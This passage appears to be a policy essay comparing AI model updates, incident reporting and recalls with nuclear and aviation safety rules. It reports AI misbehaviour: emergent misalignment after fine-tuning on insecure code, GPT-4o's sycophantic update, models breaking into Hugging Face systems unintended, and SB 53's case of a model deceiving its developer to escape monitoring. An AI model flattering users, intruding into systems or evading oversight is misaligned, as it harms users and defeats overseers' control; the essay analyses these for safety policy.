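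The amount of training therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect. In the Anthropic experiments, the smaller dataset had the wider benefit. But most of the alarming results come from experiments in which researchers chose bad data on purpose, and models trained on correct answers to similar questions rarely got worse. The experiments show that a small fine-tune can have a wide effect, but not that ordinary fine-tunes often do.

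### One fine-tune, two kinds of trigger

For example, a developer might train a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, so the original training would take 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A software company fine-tunes the model on 6,000 examples of about 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens. That takes 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one 13-millionth of the number used to train the original model. To reach the Commission's threshold of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would need about 13 trillion tokens, or 27 billion examples of this length. The company therefore doesn't become a provider under the one-third rule, regardless of what the examples contain.

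Now suppose that a fifth of the examples contain insecure code that nobody noticed, and that the model reacts as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. Under a test modeled on 50.59, the company would first screen the change by asking whether it could adversely affect a function in the model's safety analysis, such as refusing to give dangerous advice. The experiments on code show that it could, so the change screens in.

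For example, a safety analysis might list the original model's misalignment rate on a set of test questions as zero and set a limit of 5 percent. If the company borrows the NRC's rule for radiation doses, the permitted increase is 10 percent of the gap between the original rate and the limit, or 0.5 percentage points.

| Question, adapted from 50.59 | Result |
|---|---|
| Does misalignment increase more than minimally on ordinary questions? | No, it stays below 0.4 percent |
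| Does it increase more than minimally when the answer must look like code? | Yes, it reaches 22.3 percent |
| Could the model fail in a way the analysis doesn't cover? | Yes, if the analysis assumed that bad training on code would affect only code |
| Has the company removed or weakened a safeguard, such as a filter? | No |
| Has it changed the method of testing? | No, if it uses the same questions and grading |

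The company would therefore need a new assessment, and the effect-based test gives a better answer than the computation threshold, but only because someone asked for answers in the form of code. If the safety analysis had contained only ordinary questions and had not ruled out wider failures, the company could have answered every question honestly and released the model without a new assessment.

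### The missing safety analysis

Most AI models have no equivalent of a reactor's safety analysis report. Developers publish reports on the tests they ran before release, but each chooses its own tests, and no regulator has approved the results as a baseline.

An agreed analysis would have to state which behaviors matter, how often each may occur, and which prompts and tools the figures apply to. It would also need a fixed way of measuring those behaviors, for the same reason the NRC controls changes to a plant's calculations. If a company could switch to easier questions, it could always show that its model hadn't become worse.

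Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure how far a modified model differs from the original. One is to estimate each model's level in several broad abilities and add up the differences. The other is to give both models the same multiple-choice questions and see how often they choose the same answer, after allowing for chance:

**Adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

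Suppose both models answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, they would both be right 64 percent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3 percent of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3 percent. If they agree on 90 percent of the questions, the adjusted figure is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A figure of 1 would mean they always agree.

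The study favors comparing abilities for general-purpose models and leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers. It leaves for later work how to include a model's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it can do. That is a large omission for safety because emergent misalignment is mainly a change in propensity, so the model trained on poisonous recipes might well count as unchanged if only its abilities are compared.

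Rare behavior is difficult to measure. Dubiński and colleagues asked each model eight questions 100 times each. If all 800 answers are fine, the true rate of bad answers to those questions could still be as high as about 0.37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a service that answered a million comparable questions a day would give about 3,700 bad answers. A company can narrow the range by testing more, but it has to know which questions to ask.

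The baseline also has to stay fixed. If a company compares each monthly version only with the previous one, a model could become slightly worse 12 times a year without ever failing. CERRE suggests regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed version would serve much the same purpose, and the company could automate most of it.

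### Would re-testing delay safety fixes?

Developers often change a model to make it safer. If users discover a phrase that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the developer may be able to block it within hours by adjusting a filter or training the model a little more. Requiring a six-week assessment first would leave the weakness open for that whole time. CERRE also warns that an overly broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems.

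A little more training can repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that they had trained on insecure code, using 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment rate on their questions fell to 0.1 percent.

This is a good argument against fully assessing every update, but a weaker one against testing updates at all, because a fix is also a change and may work less well than it seems to. Dubiński and colleagues gave a similar model 10,000 examples of good conversation. It then did almost perfectly on the usual questions, but 0.41 percent of its answers were still misaligned when it had to format them as code. That is a large improvement, but the original model's rate was zero. A developer using the standard test would see a near-perfect result and might not test further.

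AI developers could avoid most of the delay by screening changes first, as reactor owners do under 50.59. They could run automated tests on every update, including questions that resemble the new training data, and do a full assessment only if the results got worse or the model gained new tools or a new purpose. For an urgent fix, they could release the update first and finish the assessment within a fixed time, much as the FAA can issue an emergency directive before completing its risk calculation.

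Deciding what a quick test can leave out is harder. CERRE points out that EU guidance on product safety lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects of a product that a change doesn't affect. An airline that replaces a seat doesn't have to test the engines again. Unaffected aspects are hard to identify in a language model, because fine-tuning it on code may also change the medical advice it gives.

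## Correcting an AI model that is already in use

Testing each new version makes developers less likely to release a faulty one, but some faults still get through. The developer then has to notice the fault, judge how serious it is, choose a remedy and apply it to every copy in use. The FAA has written procedures for each of these tasks. AI developers mostly devise their own, and the law imposes duties only for the most serious faults.

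### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user "sycophancy". VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported delusions.

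OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them on qualities such as accuracy and safety, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had limited flattery.

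Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for flattery and had no release test for it, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave the test results and user trial more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

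The user trial was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model to get more thumbs-up clicks. Flattery would tend to improve the model's results in the trial, even though it made the model worse for users.

OpenAI had begun the release on Thursday, April 24. It watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it revised the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). Some people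 therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics were good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, to give more weight to expert testers' judgments, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

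These changes address what went wrong, but OpenAI chose them itself and can drop them. No regulator was responsible for checking whether they worked, whereas an FAA engineer checks this after a directive.

### Faults that take longer to notice

OpenAI found the flattery within days because it was obvious to many people. In 2026, Anthropic took longer to explain why some users were complaining that Claude Code, its tool for writing software, had become worse. In a report on April 23, the company traced the complaints to three changes it had made.

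| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4: less reasoning by default | Faster answers | Less capable work on difficult tasks | April 7 |
| March 26: old reasoning deleted when a user returned to an idle session | Faster restarts | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the tool became forgetful | April 10 |
| April 16: an instruction in the system prompt to write less | Shorter answers | Worse code | April 20 |

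None of these changes altered the model's weights. They affected different groups of users on different dates, so the complaints looked inconsistent, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problem at first. The company had tested the new system prompt for weeks before using it, but only a wider set of tests, run during the investigation, showed a drop of 3 percent on one measure.

A model that writes worse code is usually less dangerous than one that encourages a user's delusion. But a dangerous fault could be just as hard to notice, particularly if it appeared only in certain conversations, and the users it harmed might not know anything had gone wrong.

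### What developers must report, and when

The EU and California both require AI developers to report some incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds precise deadlines for the most advanced general-purpose models, because the AI Act only requires their developers to report "without undue delay".

| Rule | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
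| EU code of practice, most advanced models | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53, frontier models | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The deadlines for high-risk systems will have little effect until the Act's postponed duties begin. In California, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must also accept reports from the public and, from 2027, publish a yearly summary without names.

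Aircraft manufacturers have 24 hours to report certain failures, whether or not anyone has died. The AI rules mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, developers must report a stolen model or a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The main exception is for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The developer must report this even if no one has been hurt, provided that it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

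Neither the flattery nor the coding tool's forgetfulness would have met California's definition, and a more serious case might not have either. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. SB 53 apparently did not require a report of the break-in if nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion and the models did not deceive OpenAI.

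A wider duty to report would produce many trivial reports, as it does in aviation. But the FAA can sort those reports and look for patterns. In the MD-11 case, the early bearing failures that caused no accident were the most useful warning. For AI, it would make sense to require reports of a few defined kinds of near miss, such as a model entering a computer system without permission.

### Estimating how much harm a fault will do

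An AI developer could adapt the FAA's fleet-risk calculation by counting conversations in place of flight hours.

Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with a flattering update during the four days it is in use. One conversation in 100 concerns a serious personal problem, and the model gives dangerously agreeable advice in 2 percent of those. One such answer in 100,000 leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened.

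1. **Exposure:** 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million conversations.
2. **Failures:** 10 million × 0.02 = 200,000 dangerous answers.
3. **Expected deaths:** 200,000 × 0.00001 = 2.

At this rate, the update would reach the FAA's guideline of 3 deaths for a large airliner in six days. It would take about 14 hours if one dangerous answer in 10,000 led to a death, and 60 days if one in a million did. The developer's decision to act tonight or wait for a better fix therefore depends heavily on how often dangerous answers lead to deaths, which developers know very little about.

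| Input | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The developer can count users and conversations | Download counts, which don't show how much anyone uses a copy |
| Failure rate | Tests on chosen questions, plus samples of real use where privacy rules allow | Tests of the original version, but rarely of altered copies |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | No routine measurement | No routine measurement |

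Investigators nearly always know when an airliner has crashed, but an AI developer usually does not find out when someone quits a job or stops taking medicine after talking to its chatbot. Even a careful investigator may be unable to tell whether the person would have done it anyway. Regulators could collect reports from doctors and crisis lines, much as they do for drug side effects. These reports would reveal some harms but miss many, and they would not give a reliable estimate of how often such harms occur.

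Publicity can also raise a model's failure rate overnight, whereas a crack in a door frame doesn't spread faster because people know about it. If someone posts a phrase that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, thousands of people may try it that day, and those most likely to try it are not typical users. An average rate from ordinary conversations would be badly misleading for this kind of fault.

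AI law also has no equivalent of the FAA's guideline for deaths spread over many events. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident, so a fault that killed 200 people one at a time would not count as catastrophic. Even a rough guideline for total harm would help developers decide how quickly to act, as long as they showed how that decision depended on the uncertain inputs.

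### Choosing a remedy

Developers have more remedies than airlines do, and some take only hours, but each can introduce a fault of its own.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it may bring |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | A fault that arrived with an update | The return of faults that the update had fixed |
| Revised system prompt | Tone, and habits that instructions can change | Worse work on other tasks |
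| Added filter | Dangerous requests or answers that software can recognize | Refusal of harmless requests; false confidence if people can rephrase the dangerous ones |
| Retraining | A fault in the weights | New behavior elsewhere, or a fault that survives where nobody tests |
| Withdrawal | Any fault, if the developer hosts every copy | Loss of a service that people depend on |

OpenAI sensibly changed GPT-4o's system prompt first, as an interim measure, and then restored a version that hundreds of millions of people had already used. Airbus did much the same with the A320's flight-control software. But a rollback helps only if the older version lacks the fault. If researchers discover that a model can help design a pathogen, the previous three versions may be able to do it too.

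A system prompt does not change the model's weights, so the fault is still there if users find a way around the instructions or a business customer replaces them. Even a harmless-looking instruction can damage other work, as an instruction to write less did in Claude Code. A filter also leaves the fault in place, because it screens the model's answers without changing what the model tends to do.

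Retraining is the only remedy in the table that corrects the weights without giving up the update's improvements, but it takes longer and is harder to check. In the experiments on models trained on insecure code, further training removed nearly all of the bad behavior on standard questions, but some remained when the answer had to look like code. For an urgent fault, a developer would usually do best to roll back or filter first, then retrain and test properly.

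### Hosted models and published weights

OpenAI could withdraw its update in a day because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Once OpenAI changes the model there, all users get the change, whether or not they know about it. Correcting an airliner fleet takes longer because mechanics have to reach each airplane.

A hosted update spreads a new fault as fast as it spreads a correction. It may also unexpectedly change the behavior of a product that a hospital or bank has built on the model. For this reason, some developers let business customers stay on a fixed version for a time, though those customers keep the old faults until they switch.

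Other developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then download the file, copy it, fine-tune it and run it offline. After the GPT-4o case, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that with an open model, "you can't roll these things back." If a developer later finds a fault, it can take the file off its own page, warn people and publish a better version, but it can't delete the copies people already have.

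An airworthiness directive works because the FAA can specify which airplanes it covers and who must act. Each US airliner has a registration, a serial number and an operator with a legal duty to comply, but copies of an AI model's published weights have none of these. A developer can identify exact copies by their hash, a short code computed from every number in the file, but even the slightest fine-tuning changes the hash. A company that has fine-tuned a faulty model also has to repeat that training on the corrected version and test the result, much as an airline with a modified jet may need an alternative method of compliance.

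A directive for published weights could still help if it bound the companies that offer the model to the public, and the websites and cloud services that distribute or run it. There are fewer of them than there are people with copies, and most have something to lose if they ignore the directive. It would not reach a criminal with a copy on a private computer, who would worry a regulator most if the fault were an ability to help with cyberattacks. That kind of fault needs a different remedy, such as repairing the software that the model can attack.

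Publishing a model's weights also has safety benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model, find faults that its developer missed and publish corrections. Users can keep a good version when the developer releases a worse one. These benefits are real when the fault is flattery or bad code, but they are much less reassuring when one uncorrected copy could do great damage.

### Who can order a correction

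In the EU, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall aims to get existing copies returned or disabled. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can order similar measures for AI systems that use a model, and must generally set a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

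The Commission could make a hosted model unavailable across the EU this way. If a model's weights have been published, the Commission could stop the developer from offering them, and national authorities could act against businesses that use the model, but no one could recall every copy.

The United States has no general power to recall an AI model, although the FDA can act against medical software. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect. Anthropic had just released two powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. An unnamed official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials had asked the company to pause the release, without success. On June 12, the department sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic then cut off all customers' access to both models,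 according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations on June 26. Until then, the loss of the model had weakened the cyber defenses of allies around the world, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks.

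This was fast, but it was a poor substitute for an airworthiness directive, which is a published rule. The Commerce Department instead sent a private letter, which became public because Bloomberg obtained it. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The legal basis is also unsettled. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review blog asks whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad. Export rules also generally don't cover material that anyone can freely download, so this approach probably wouldn't work for published weights.

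Other federal measures are voluntary. An executive order that month invited developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The order stated that this did not authorize mandatory licensing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished the details in August but had not published them by September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Hiscott and Hendrycks' *AISN #83* (2026) reports that six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on September 29.

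A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. It has not become law.

### The November 2026 proposals

Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to create a formal power of this kind that applies before release as well as after. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models.

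Under the testing proposal, government agencies or private firms they license would examine advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could then block a release or stop a training run. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh compares the combined effect to a license to train, since the agency could act even without an imminent danger.

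The reason to start so early is that some faults cause harm before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is working toward becoming an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. A company can use a model internally for months before customers see it, and a thief could steal its weights in that time.

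Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on a trial basis, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that large developers can spread the fixed cost of audits over a single family of models, but businesses that run many small custom models can't.

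Anthropic could afford these rules more easily than a start-up, and it had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the essay appeared. But Sacks's objection depends on whom the law covers. If it applied only to developers that spend enormous sums on training, as SB 53 roughly does, most businesses with small custom models would not have to pay for audits. His objection is stronger if Congress sets the threshold low or leaves it fixed while training becomes cheaper.

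Exempting small models carries its own risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and strip of safeguards. Many custom models begin as copies of a larger one, so it is more practical to have the original developer test its model before publishing the weights. If a regulator approves too much in a hosted model, it can order a correction later, but once a model's weights are published, no later order can reach every copy.
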